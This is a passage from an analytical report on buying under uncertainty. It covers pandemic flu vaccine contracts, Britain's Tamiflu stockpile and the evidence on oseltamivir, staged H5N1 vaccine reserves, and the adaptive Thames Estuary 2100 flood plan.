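Hine defends the British order as insurance against a severe virus. That is a good argument for reserving enough vaccine for everyone, but not for giving up the right to cancel. In June ministers did not know how severe the disease would be or how many doses each person would need. They could expect to learn more about both while the companies were still producing the vaccine, so the option to cancel was valuable even without hindsight.

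But by then they had little chance of getting a break clause from GSK. Ruellan told the French committee that in the summer of 2009 governments were competing for vaccine, and companies did not have to compete for customers. A better time to insist on a break clause was 2007, when companies were bidding for a contract and the pandemic had not begun. Hine recommended that future agreements leave the final quantity flexible.

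### Production and contracts since 2009

The largest change in production speed has come from messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, so a manufacturer can start from the gene sequence and does not have to grow the virus. In 2009, the first American injections came more than five months after the flu virus's sequence was published. In 2020, Moderna shipped vaccine for its first trial about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus. Testing then took until December, and a new flu vaccine would also need some testing, so faster production would remove only part of the delay.

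Manufacturers still make most flu vaccine in eggs, and political support for the faster mRNA method has weakened. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. At that point, governments could not count on having the faster method ready for the next flu pandemic.

Since 2009, vaccine makers and governments have promised poorer countries better access to pandemic vaccines. Under a WHO framework adopted in 2011, companies that receive pandemic flu samples agree to share some of the benefits. Nine vaccine makers later signed agreements to donate between 7.5% and 10% of their production as they made it, rather than after supplying richer customers. The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 set a target of 20% for vaccines and other products, at least half of it donated, but left the details to an annex that countries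 still had to negotiate.

Rich countries' contracts did not become consistently more flexible. In 2022 the European Commission reserved up to 85 million doses of GSK's pandemic flu vaccine, a joint arrangement of the kind Hine had advised Britain against. But for COVID-19, governments again committed to buying far more than they needed. Thornton and colleagues found that by August 2020, before any regulator had licensed a vaccine, some rich countries had ordered about five doses per person. Much of the over-ordering was a deliberate hedge in case several of the vaccines failed. Thornton and colleagues suggest that international agencies and poorer countries should instead be able to buy options, which cost less and give them the right to order later.

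Poland, which bought no H1N1 vaccine in 2009, had too much COVID-19 vaccine. *Wasted vaccines*, a report by the state auditor NIK, found that Poland had passed on about 27.6 million doses, worth 1.4 billion złoty, to other countries by the end of 2022. In 2023 Poland rejected a revised contract with Pfizer. Its health minister said that under it the company wanted about half the full price for doses it would never deliver. Pfizer then sued, The BMJ reported. By comparison, France paid about 13% of the price to cancel its H1N1 vaccine doses in 2010.

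## Drug trials and stockpile audits of flu antivirals

In 2009 the pandemic flu vaccine arrived too late to protect most people at the peak. Planners had long expected such a delay and intended to rely on antiviral drugs until a vaccine was ready. From about 2005, as the bird flu H5N1 spread, many governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu. Britain spent £424 million on it over seven years. For most of that time Roche had not released the full reports of its trials, and no trial was large enough to show whether the drug saves lives.

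### What Britain bought, and why

Oseltamivir blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that flu viruses need to release new particles from an infected cell. The drug acts on both influenza A and B, according to The SGEM (2026), a podcast that reviews evidence for emergency doctors. A government could therefore buy it without knowing which strain was coming, and store it for years.

A vaccine made in advance against one likely strain lacks that flexibility. *Cost-effectiveness of Pharmaceutical-based Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Strategies* modelled a pandemic in Australia and found that the best plan usually combined such a vaccine with antivirals. In scenarios where the vaccine had a 50% chance of being useless against the strain that emerged, antivirals alone were usually better.

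In 2006 the Department of Health bought enough Tamiflu for 25% of the population, according to *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), a report by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office. In 2008 the department planned to raise its antiviral stock to cover 80%, and it briefly reached that level in 2009 before settling on 50%. By the spring of 2013 it had bought nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu, at about £10.60 each.

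The department's economists justified the 2008 expansion by estimating a net benefit of about £32 billion a year in the worst case, for a package that also included other measures. They assumed that antivirals would cut hospital admissions and deaths by 40–50%. But a Cabinet Office review had found no published evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, and very little that they prevented complications or hospital admissions. The government's scientific advisers on pandemic flu inferred the 40–50% figure from that limited evidence and some unpublished work.

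The economists' results also gave a reason to buy less. Even in the worst case, covering 50% of the population was only slightly better than covering 25%, because the economists assumed that doctors would treat the people most at risk first. The department thought this assumption might be too optimistic. It also wanted to be able to offer the drug to everyone who fell ill, partly to keep the public's confidence.

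### The missing trial reports

Much of the early confidence in Tamiflu came from the Kaiser review, a summary of ten trials funded by Roche. In 2005 reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, relied on it when they reported that the drug cut pneumonia by two-thirds. A Japanese doctor then pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never been published. Carl Heneghan, one of the reviewers, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) that from 2009 they asked regulators, the trials' named authors and Roche for the full reports. He said that some of those authors replied that they had never seen the data, and that Roche did not agree to release the reports until April 2013.

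American regulators had been more cautious from the start. Heneghan read out two of Roche's web pages. Roche claimed 67% fewer complications such as pneumonia on its European page, but said on its American page that nobody had proved any benefit against pneumonia or death. The US regulator had asked for data on individual patients and run its own analyses, which European regulators did not do.

In *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014), the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined whether European regulators had seen all the trial data on Tamiflu. Britain's drug regulator said they had, but Cochrane replied that the European agency's files contained nothing on many large trials. NICE, which decides whether drugs are worth their price to the health service, had no legal right to demand the data. It relied on an assurance from each company's British medical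 director, who might not know about trials run abroad.

### What the full reports showed

The Cochrane team published its new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues), in April 2014. It analysed 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. The table gives the main results for adults.

| Outcome | Effect of oseltamivir |
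|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 6.3 days instead of 7, a gain of 16.8 hours |
| Hospital admission | No significant difference |
| Pneumonia, without a confirmed diagnosis | One fewer case per 100 people treated |
| Nausea | One extra case per 28 people treated |
| Vomiting | One extra case per 22 people treated |

The drug did somewhat better at prevention. When people in the same household took it as a precaution, it prevented one case of flu with symptoms for every seven people who took it. But it also caused psychiatric side effects in about 1% of the people who took it preventively.

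Some researchers think the review understated the drug's benefit. Many people with flu-like symptoms do not have flu, and an antiviral can't help them. A reply to *WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir*, an article in The BMJ, points out that the gain was 25 hours in an analysis limited to patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. That figure is the better measure of the drug's effect on flu, while the review's lower figure is closer to what a stockpile would achieve if doctors gave the drug to everyone with a fever and a cough.

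Heneghan told MPs on the committee that the drug had no effect on pneumonia or hospital admissions, which went further than the review. The review concluded that the trials "do not settle the question" of complications, because none had defined pneumonia. For hospital admissions, the margin of error was about eight or nine per 1,000 patients in either direction. If 1% of untreated patients needed a hospital bed, a 40% reduction would be four per 1,000, well inside that margin. The trials therefore neither supported nor refuted the assumption behind the 2008 purchase.

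### Patients from the 2009 pandemic

Dame Sally Davies, the government's chief medical officer, answered that the Cochrane review covered seasonal flu, and that she had evidence from a pandemic. Researchers had pooled the records of 29,234 patients from 78 studies of the 2009 virus. She said mortality was halved among patients treated within 48 hours of their first symptoms and a fifth lower among those treated later. *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* reports a 19% reduction in the odds of death for treated hospital patients overall.

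These patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, so treated and untreated patients may have differed in other ways. Heneghan argued that doctors tended to give the drug to people who were less ill. The timing of treatment can also bias the comparison. Suppose two equally sick patients reach hospital. One dies within hours, before receiving oseltamivir, while the other survives the night and starts it in the morning. The records then show an untreated patient who died and a treated patient who lived, although the drug made no difference to either.

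Wolkewitz and Schumacher (2016), in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A*, corrected for this error in the records of 1,391 British patients. The apparent effect on deaths disappeared, although their result was compatible with anything from a 36% reduction in the death rate to a 66% increase. Treated patients left hospital about three days sooner. Bias could also explain part of that difference, but a real reduction would matter in a pandemic, when hospitals run out of beds.

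Later observational work still suggests that the drug helps. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*, a study of 11,073 patients, used hospital records to imitate a randomised trial. The death rate was 1.8 percentage points lower among those who received oseltamivir early, or about one fewer death per 56 patients.

### Why trials in ordinary flu could not settle it

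Few people in the seasonal trials were ill enough to die. If one untreated patient in 1,000 dies, a trial would need more than 90,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halves the death rate. That is about ten times as many as in all 20 oseltamivir trials together. People also have some immunity to seasonal flu, but may have little or none to a pandemic strain. In a pandemic, the drug might help more, or the illness might progress too fast for it to help.

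A trial during the 2009 pandemic could have answered the question. Davies recalled that an ethics committee had thought it wrong to give some patients no treatment. Fiona Godlee, the editor of The BMJ, told MPs that it would be unethical not to run a trial in the next pandemic, because doctors would otherwise be just as ignorant in the one after that.

Richard Bacon, the MP who led the questioning, could not see why a pandemic should change the verdict, because if a drug does not work "it does not work". Sir Andrew Dillon, the head of NICE, replied that the risk was different. Dillon was right that a government facing a catastrophe can sensibly pay for a drug that only might work. But Bacon also had a point, because a larger threat does not make the drug more likely to work, and the government still has to estimate that likelihood.

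The chance that the drug works can decide whether a stockpile is worth buying. Lugnér and Postma calculated that the Dutch stockpile was worth buying if the chance of a pandemic within 30 years was at least 29%, assuming treatment halves deaths. If there is only an even chance that the drug works that well, and otherwise it saves nobody, the expected benefit halves and the threshold roughly doubles to 58%, well above the 37% estimated from past pandemics. With lost production included, the threshold rises only from 11% to about 22%, so the stockpile is still worth buying.

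### The first trial in intensive care

No randomised trial had tested oseltamivir in critically ill patients until REMAP-CAP, an international trial that compares several treatments at once. Burrell, Webb and Cheng, who were among the investigators, report in *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer* that about 20% of the patients who received the drug died within 90 days, compared with 14% of those who received no antiviral. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and published the results in summer 2026. They calculated a 98% probability that the drug had done harm.

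The data are less conclusive than that figure suggests. Only 442 patients took part. About 17 of the 124 who received no antiviral died, and another seven deaths in that group would have removed the difference. The patients on oseltamivir were also sicker at the start. Adjusting for this widened the gap from 5.8 percentage points to 9.7, so the size of the harm depends heavily on the statistical model. Doctors at 60 of the 139 hospitals were unwilling to withhold the drug, so every patient there received it. When the investigators compared only patients who could have been assigned to either group, the apparent harm was much smaller and very uncertain. The SGEM's reviewers listed all these weaknesses and still advised against routine use in such patients.

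Other experts were less persuaded. RECOVERY, a large British trial, is also testing oseltamivir in hospital patients and had 458 people in that comparison by May 2026. Its independent safety committee examined both sets of data and saw "no cogent reason" to change anything, its chairman wrote in a letter (Sandercock, 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report*). The trial's *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026) says a major unknown harm is possible but would be very surprising after decades of use.

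Official advice is now split. Australia recommended in 2026 that intensive care units pause use of the drug. In August, WHO and the American CDC still advised giving it to patients with severe flu. WHO's recommendation is conditional, and *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* limits it to treatment within 48 hours of the first symptoms.

For stockpiles, the timing of treatment matters most. The typical patient in REMAP-CAP had been ill for five days and was already on a ventilator or other life support. Planners bought Tamiflu to treat people at home within two days of falling ill, which the trial did not test. The trial does weaken the case for keeping a reserve for the sickest patients, the use that even Godlee had thought might be justified.

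### Write-offs, expiry and resistance

Between 2009 and 2013 Britain used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu, mostly during the pandemic, and wrote off 10 million. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because drugs expire and pandemics are rare. But 6.5 million of the units, worth £74 million, were written off because of poor record-keeping. The health service had sent them around the country, and when the unused packs came back, nobody could show that they had stayed below 25°C.

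This loss is partly a result of the need to deliver the drug quickly. It has to reach patients within two days, which is a reason to store it close to them, as *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recommends. But the more places hold the drug, the harder it is to track how they store it. Speed was also a problem in Britain, where the Department of Health's own review found that patients in 2009 may often have received Tamiflu too late for it to help.

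Antivirals expire, so maintaining a stockpile is a continuing expense. The Australian modellers assumed that a course cost A$32, lasted five years and cost A$0.50 a year to store. At those prices, keeping one course available for 30 years costs A$207, before discounting. A government can reduce this by testing old stock and extending its expiry date if the drug is still potent. Doubling the shelf life to ten years would cut the cost to A$111. But an extension requires good storage records, because testing a few packs reveals little about others that may have been stored in the heat.

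Flu viruses can also become resistant to the drug, which would make a stockpile useless against them. Britain guarded against this by buying enough Relenza, a similar drug from GSK, for 15% of the population. This cost £136 million, almost a quarter of its total spending on antivirals. The Australian modellers assumed that a constant 10% of viruses would be resistant. They acknowledged that resistance might grow as people used the drug, and in that case a stockpile would become less effective just when a country was relying on it.

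### Buying once and buying again

The first British purchase was reasonable given what people knew in 2006. H5N1 had killed about 40% of people known to have caught it, by Davies's figure, and a vaccine would take at least six months. WHO recommended antivirals, and the Cochrane reviewers had themselves reported a large effect on pneumonia. Roche was warning that it could not supply latecomers. Officials might have noticed that Roche claimed much less for its drug in America, but that was a reason to limit the purchase, and enough for a quarter of the population was fairly modest.

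The 2008 expansion is much harder to defend. By then the Cabinet Office had stated in writing that evidence was lacking, and the department's own figures showed little gain from covering more than 25% of the population. The National Audit Office, however, considers any stock covering 25% to 50% good value. It also recommended that the department find out how far the drugs reduce complications and deaths, and commission independent research if necessary.

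From 2009 the department should have demanded the full trial reports before each repeat purchase. The Cochrane reviewers spent four years asking for them with little bargaining power, but the department was one of Roche's large customers and could have refused to buy more until the reports were released. Waiting carried little risk because it already owned a large stock. In January 2014 the committee asked the department to review the size of the stockpile before spending another £49 million, and noted that the patent would expire in 2016. Waiting two years would probably have brought a lower price as well as better information.

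The reports might not have changed the decision. After the Cochrane review came out, Davies told the committee, "I would spend it again." The reports covered mostly healthy people with seasonal flu, so they could not show whether the drug prevents deaths in a pandemic. But they would have exposed that gap years earlier and might have prompted someone to start a hospital trial sooner.

Expiry dates make it easier for a government to insist on evidence before buying more drugs. If a fifth of the stock expires each year, the government can hold back one year's order until it gets the data and still have drugs for an emergency. The RECOVERY trial could supply the next useful evidence. It already recruits flu patients every winter, so it would not have to start from scratch in a pandemic.

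## Laboratory and stock records of H5N1 vaccines

Unlike Tamiflu, a flu vaccine works well only against viruses similar to the strain it was made from, and in 2009 the matched vaccine came too late for most people. Manufacturers make a pre-pandemic vaccine in advance from a strain that experts consider dangerous, so that it can be ready on the first day of a pandemic. But the pandemic virus may differ so much from that strain that the vaccine does little against it, a problem planners call strain mismatch.

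H5N1, a bird flu, has long been the favourite candidate for the next flu pandemic. Between 2003 and early 2008 it infected more than 360 people and killed more than 230 of them, according to WHO's *Options for the use of human H5N1 influenza vaccines* (2008). In 2005 the United States founded a national stockpile of H5N1 vaccine, meant to protect 20 million critical workers. The only flu pandemic since then was caused by an H1N1 virus, so the stockpiled vaccine was the wrong one.

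### Seeds, bulk and filled vials

A government can pause vaccine production at several points and store what it has made so far. *Vaccines for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response* (Oshansky, 2024) describes a US stockpile that combines all the forms in the table. Oshansky works for BARDA, the US agency that develops and buys medicines for emergencies.

| Form | Work left | Storage life | Time until use |
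|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate virus, adapted for factory growth and kept as seed lots | Growing, testing and filling the vaccine | Depends on how fast the wild virus changes | US target of three months for the first doses |
| Bulk antigen, the viral protein that the immune system learns to recognise | Filling and approval | Still worked after 10–12 years | Two to three months for an American order in 2024 |
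| Adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response | Mixing with antigen | Still worked after 2–7 years | As soon as antigen is available |
| Filled vials and syringes | Delivery, and sometimes approval | Under four months for Finland's first batch | Days or weeks |

The further production goes, the more the government has spent and the more it loses if the strain is wrong. Lee, Tok and colleagues (2009) assumed in *Economic Analysis of Pandemic Influenza Vaccination Strategies in Singapore* that a finished dose costs about $20 and that giving one person two doses costs about $46 in all. BARDA updates its seed lots continuously but buys bulk antigen and finished vaccine only "as funding allows".

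The figures for antigen and adjuvant come from a BARDA trial, *Safety and immunogenicity of influenza A(H5N1) vaccine stored up to twelve years* (2019). Researchers gave healthy adults the oldest antigen in the stockpile, and it produced as many antibodies as it had when new. Adding adjuvant strengthened the response at every dose of antigen. The doses ranged from 7.5 to 90 micrograms, according to trials.co's *Assess the Safety & Immunogenicity of Stored Inactivated Influenza H5N1 Virus Vaccine*, so with adjuvant the same amount of antigen might provide up to twelve times as many doses. The same adjuvant can also be used in a vaccine against a different strain.

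One of the main American plans combines Sanofi's antigen with GSK's adjuvant, and staff would have to mix the two at the bedside. Even with both in stock, regulators need trial data before they can authorise the combination in an emergency, and BARDA's trial was still recruiting in October 2024.

Only the filled doses are ready on the first day of a pandemic. In May 2024 American officials said they could ship hundreds of thousands of doses within weeks and up to 100 million within three to four months, according to The Daily Guardian's *Two Potential Bird Flu Vaccines Could be Available Within Weeks, If Needed* (2024). An H5N1 vaccine normally takes two doses, three weeks apart, so 100 million doses would cover 50 million people. Someone who received a first dose 13 weeks into a pandemic would be protected at about week 18. In 1957 and 1968 the American epidemic peaked 14 or 15 weeks after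 the first detection, so a pandemic that moved as fast would peak before most of these doses could protect anyone.

### Old stock against new viruses

H5N1 has split into many clades, or groups of related viruses. The clade now spreading in birds and cattle, 2.3.4.4b, differs from the strains in the early stockpile. Three studies tested blood from vaccinated adults against this clade.

| Year of the vaccine's strain | People tested | Response to recent 2.3.4.4b viruses |
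|---|---|---|
| 2004 or 2005 | 68, across three vaccines | Antibodies rose markedly in 60–95% of those given an adjuvanted vaccine |
| 2014 | 74 | 57% reached a neutralising level of 40 |
| 2020 | 30 | 97% reached a level of 40 on a different test, up from 7% before vaccination |

The first result comes from *Licensed H5N1 vaccines generate cross-neutralizing antibodies* (2024), and CIDRAP's *Study suggests earlier US-licensed H5N1 vaccines prompt antibodies to current strain* gives its sample size. People needed two doses of the 2005 strain or three of the 2004 strain. The study suggests using these vaccines as a bridge until updated ones are ready. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-existing cross-reactive immunity to highly pathogenic avian influenza*, tested the 2014 strain, and Liedes, Reinholm and colleagues (2025), in *Influenza A(H5N8) vaccine induces humoral and cell-mediated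 immunity*, tested the 2020 strain in Finland. (Both of those vaccines use an H5N8 virus, which has the same main surface protein, H5.)

The studies used different tests and thresholds, so we cannot use their percentages to rank the vaccines precisely. But a vaccine strain about twenty years old, given with an adjuvant, still raised antibodies against the current clade in most recipients. By comparison, Li and colleagues found hardly any antibodies against the H5 protein in 1,794 blood samples from 723 Americans. Many people had antibodies against the virus's other surface protein, N1, from earlier infections with ordinary flu, and these might make the illness milder.

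It is less clear how far this protection would extend to a future virus. *Increase in H5N1 Vaccine Antibodies Confers Cross-Neutralization of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (Huang, Yu and Pan, 2025) tested blood from vaccinated people against 17 imitation viruses and found broad protection only where antibody levels were high. In a 2026 ferret study listed in ESWI's *Scientific Papers*, a single mutation weakened the response to the 2020 strain up to eightfold, and the response to more distant clades was limited. Nobody knows which new mutations a virus would carry once it had adapted to spread between people.

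No one knows what antibody level protects a person from H5N1. WHO called this gap an important obstacle in 2008, and it remains one because too few people catch the virus for a trial to measure how much illness a vaccine prevents.

An old vaccine may also help people who received it years ago. Nine of the Finnish participants were laboratory workers who had received H5N1 vaccine between 2009 and 2018. After one dose of the new vaccine, all nine had antibodies above the protective threshold on both tests, and their average level on the neutralisation test was about 17 times that of people vaccinated for the first time. If this holds more widely, people vaccinated in advance would need only one dose in a pandemic, so the same supply would protect twice as many of them, three weeks sooner. But nine people is a very small sample, and five of them had already had four or six doses.

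### A weak vaccine early or a good one late

In *A model-based economic analysis of pre-pandemic influenza vaccination cost-effectiveness*, Halder, Kelso and Milne (2014) compared vaccinating everyone beforehand with a poorly matched vaccine to waiting six months for a well-matched one. They simulated both plans in Albany, an Australian town of about 30,000 people. Their program moved each resident between home and school or work twice a day. Whenever an infectious person met a susceptible one, chance determined whether the virus passed on. They ran each scenario 40 times and averaged the results.

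In the early plan, everyone receives two doses of a 30% effective vaccine before the pandemic, and the town repeats this every ten years with an updated vaccine. In the late plan, a 75% effective vaccine arrives six months after the pandemic begins and reaches 1% of the population a day. In a third scenario, the early vaccine fails completely, so the town pays for both vaccines. The table gives the results for a moderate pandemic, in which each case initially infects 1.9 others and 0.25% of people with symptoms die. Life-years saved are per 10,000 people.

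| Other measures | Early vaccine, 30% effective | Early vaccine fails, late one follows | Late vaccine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 312 life-years at $13,622 each | 4 at $1.63 million | 4 at $1.02 million |
| Eight weeks of distancing, plus antivirals | 415 at $12,096 | 253 at $29,684 | 253 at $20,079 |
| Distancing until vaccination ends, plus antivirals | 429 at $15,897 | 421 at $24,846 | 421 at $19,074 |

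The late vaccine saved almost nobody when used alone, because the epidemic had passed. A weak vaccine did much better because it also slowed the spread. If it cuts everyone's chance of infection by 30%, each case infects about 1.3 others instead of 1.9, and far fewer people fall ill. The late vaccine could save nearly as many life-years if the town kept up distancing for months, but the lost work made that expensive.

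The costs per life-year include losses from illness that would have occurred under any plan. The vaccine alone cost $2.43 million per 10,000 people over 30 years, or $243 per person. At that rate, a country the size of the United States would pay about $80 billion, even if no pandemic came.

We can use these figures to work out how likely a match has to be for the early vaccine to be worth its cost. If a pandemic comes and the town also uses eight weeks of distancing and antivirals, each extra life-year the vaccine saves costs about $15,000 at a 50% chance of a match and about $135,000 at a 10% chance. The only flu pandemic since 2005 was caused by a different subtype from the one in the vaccine. That is a reason for caution about the odds, although one case can't establish them.

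Lee and colleagues found a weaker case for vaccination when they compared it with antiviral treatment alone in Singapore, in a pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968. If the pandemic came while the first stock was still usable, vaccination paid for itself only if the vaccine was more than 55% effective. With a 20% chance of mismatch, the vaccine had to be more than 65% effective, and with a chance above 50%, vaccination never paid for itself.

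Much of the disagreement comes from how the models are built. The Singapore model fixes the share of people who would fall ill without a vaccine, so vaccination protects only those who receive it. It also assumes that antivirals prevent 70% of deaths among people under 65 who take them in time, which is more than any trial has shown and leaves little for a vaccine to add. The Australian model includes the effect of vaccination on spread, but it assumes that everybody accepts two injections before the disease arrives.

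The Singapore model was also based on a stock that lasts only three or five years, much less than BARDA's trial later found. If a pandemic is equally likely in any of the next ten years and the vaccine is 60% effective, the model's figures imply that the stock is worth $5.37 per person for each year it lasts. A stock that lasts five years is then worth about $27, less than its cost of $46, but one that lasts ten years is worth about $54. If the same risk is spread over 30 years, even a stock that lasts twelve years is worth only about $21. A long shelf life therefore helps, but not enough to justify a stock for everyone against a moderate pandemic that may be decades away. For a pandemic that killed more than 5% of those who fell ill, Lee and colleagues found that a stock could be worth its cost even if the vaccine was only 20% effective.

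### Buying in steps since 2022

The current clade reached wild birds in the United States around the start of 2022. BARDA's response is a good example of staging:

1. In March 2022, a month after the virus appeared in American poultry, BARDA hired manufacturers to prepare seed lots. They finished by May.
2. In September it paid for two clinical trials, and in the first half of 2023 it bought more bulk antigen.
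3. In March 2024 American dairy cattle were found to be infected. In April and May BARDA ordered companies to turn some of its bulk antigen into finished vaccine. The plan was for 4.8 million doses, the first of them due in July.
4. By September it had bought more finished vaccine, bulk antigen and seed lots.

BARDA could have stopped at each step without paying for the remaining steps. Officials also kept the decision to make vaccine separate from the decision to use it, as critics of the 1976 programme had wanted. In July 2024 they were not recommending vaccination for farm workers, because infections were mild and the virus showed no sign of spreading more easily. But Oshansky's account of this "metered response" does not include a trigger for starting vaccination.

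By 10 September 2025 the United States had confirmed 70 human cases in this outbreak. Most were mild, and 65 were linked to infected cattle or poultry. Worldwide, about 5% of the 84 people known to have caught the virus in 2024 died, far below the earlier rate, partly because surveillance was finding more mild cases. The virus has kept spreading among animals, and Gavi's *Bird flu* reported its arrival in Australia in June 2026.

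Other governments bought small amounts. Britain's health security agency announced in December 2024 that it had secured more than five million doses, and Canada announced plans for 500,000 in 2025. At two doses per person, the British order covers about 4% of the population and the Canadian order less than 1%. Fifteen European countries jointly ordered 665,000 doses in 2024, with an option on 40 million more, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Assessment* (2026). The contract lasts up to four years. Even the full option would cover only 20 million people, and the factories would need time to fill the order.

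### Finland vaccinates its workers

Finland offered the vaccine to people at risk. In 2023 the virus spread from wild birds to 71 Finnish fur farms, and the authorities had about 500,000 animals killed. The government had already decided that spring to prepare to buy vaccine, but injections could not begin until European regulators approved it in June 2024. By then the outbreak was over, and surveillance had found only one infected wild bird in Finland in 2024.

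Finland received 20,000 doses, enough for 10,000 people, and had to use them by the end of September (Avian Flu Diary, 2024). Only 8.6% of the target group took a first dose and 7.5% took both. PoultryMed's *Why Europe’s First Avian Influenza Vaccination Campaign Stalled?*, drawing on an interview study by Härmä and colleagues, attributes the low uptake largely to anger over the compulsory killing of animals. Fur farmers trusted their local doctors and nurses but rejected advice from national bodies.

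The workers' refusal was also reasonable on medical grounds. Finland had detected no human infections despite all the exposure on the farms. The stronger argument for vaccinating them is that each human infection gives the virus a chance to adapt to people, but preventing that mostly benefits everyone else.

Low uptake in Finland casts doubt on the Australian simulation's assumption that everyone would be vaccinated before the pandemic. If only 7.5% of a population took both doses of a 30% effective vaccine, each case would still infect almost 1.9 others. Uptake might be higher if the vaccine were offered to a whole population, particularly if people were frightened, but the Finnish fur and poultry workers had more reason than most to accept it.

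Few countries have followed Finland. In May 2026, 27 European countries answered a survey by the EU's disease control agency, ECDC, reported in *Zoonotic influenza A(H5) vaccination in humans in EU/EEA* (2026). Five had begun vaccinating, one of them only laboratory staff, and 11 had no plans to issue recommendations. Uptake was generally low outside laboratories. ECDC concluded that countries would benefit from "scenario-based triggers" and from tested ways of delivering the vaccine. It had published a set of scenarios in December 2025, more than two years after the first fur-farm outbreaks.

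### Twenty years of upkeep

The parts of the American stockpile that depended least on the strain have stayed the most useful. Manufacturers can combine the adjuvant with a new antigen, and BARDA has held contracts with licensed manufacturers continuously since 2005, so it could order new seed lots within weeks. Licences also remain useful. In 2009, the United States already had licensed H1N1 vaccines, which spared companies trials that could have taken up to a year, according to STAT's *HHS review of a vaccine contract sparks worries about preparedness*. Companies can also switch a promise of supply to a different strain, as GSK and Sanofi did with their offers to WHO in 2009.

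The original antigen has lasted physically, but it is now a stopgap rather than the main defence. BARDA has had to update the vaccine strain, first for the 2014 viruses and again in 2022, and each new vaccine needs its own trials. Filled doses have the shortest shelf life, so it makes sense to buy them mainly for people who would use them now or in the first weeks of a pandemic. For everyone else, current seed lots, a large reserve of adjuvant and some bulk antigen are probably better value, though they would not protect most people before an early peak.

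A faster way of making vaccine would reduce the need to guess the strain. In January 2025 the US health department agreed to pay Moderna about $590 million to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu, including H5N1. The new administration reviewed the contract and cancelled it in May, along with the government's right to buy the vaccine. A wider wind-down of mRNA projects followed in August. These decisions did not reduce the existing stockpile, which had never included mRNA vaccines. But the United States gave up its most direct way of making vaccine faster, so it still depends on having stored the right strain.

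## Monitoring of the staged Thames Estuary flood plan

Flood planners know that the sea is rising, and slowly enough for them to measure the rise and adjust their plans, whereas governments that buy flu vaccine in advance have to guess which virus will come. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency and its partners published in 2012, is probably the best-known attempt to plan this way. It covers 1.42 million people in London and along the estuary, and homes worth £321 billion. The partners intend to raise the river walls in stages and eventually upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier, and the Agency revises the dates for this work as it monitors the estuary.

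After the first ten years of monitoring, the Agency brought two of the main deadlines forward. The most expensive decision, what to do about the Barrier, is now due by 2040. But in August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials thought the Barrier might need replacing ten to twenty years sooner than planned, which would make that decision urgent already.

### How the walls and the Barrier work together

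The Barrier is a line of ten steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London, and has been in use since 1982, according to IET. The walls upstream are high enough for ordinary high tides but not for a storm tide, when wind and low air pressure push extra water in from the North Sea. If forecasters expect water to overtop those walls, staff close the gates. This can protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The Barrier doesn't protect places downstream, so the walls there have to be higher.

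A rising sea threatens these defences in two ways. Storm tides will eventually be too high for the Barrier and the downstream walls. Before that, ordinary high tides will begin to reach the top of the upstream walls, so staff will have to close the gates more often. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, puts the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. With more closures, engineers would have too little time for maintenance, and the gates might fail to close when needed. Staff closed the gates 50 times in 2013–14, but the Agency told Carbon Brief that one bad winter does not exceed the limit because it is an average over time.

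Higher upstream walls therefore extend the Barrier's life, because staff can let higher tides through.

### A plan with movable dates

The plan is an *adaptive pathway*, a sequence of works that planners can speed up, slow down or exchange for another sequence as they learn more. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes three phases:

1. Until 2035, the Agency and its partners maintain the existing defences and plan the upgrades.
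2. From 2035 to 2050, they raise the walls. By 2040 they also choose what to do about the Barrier.
3. From 2050 to 2100, they carry out that choice, which has to be working by 2070, and raise the walls again.

The wall heights required at each stage stay the same when the dates change. A water level therefore triggers each stage, and the date is the planners' latest estimate of when the water will reach that level.

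The planners began with many ideas for the Barrier and narrowed them to four, which Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists as an improved Barrier, a Barrier combined with flood storage, a new barrier, and a barrier with locks. The Agency now counts seven options because it lists the possible sites separately. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, four of the seven have a very similar balance of costs and benefits:

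- upgrade the existing Barrier
- create four flood storage areas on the marshes downstream, and upgrade the Barrier later
- build a new barrier at Long Reach, near Dartford
- build a new barrier further east, at Gravesend Reach.

The other three options have locks, so ships could pass while the gates are closed, and a second set of gates to use while engineers work on the first. The Agency cannot justify the cost of these options on current projections. But it expects London to need such a barrier by 2120, whichever option it chooses by 2040, because the gates may eventually have to close on every high tide.

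Every five years the Agency reviews ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the operation of the Barrier, people and property, erosion and silt, habitat, the estuary's social and commercial value, and attitudes to flood risk. It revises the whole plan every ten years. It published the first full revision in April 2023, although it had promised it for 2022.

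### Working back from 2070

The Agency sets its decision date by working backwards, as the coastal town did for its sea wall. It expects that by about 2070 the sea will be too high for the Barrier to protect London against a 1 in 1,000 storm tide. It allows 30 years for planning, approval, design and construction, so the decision date is 2040.

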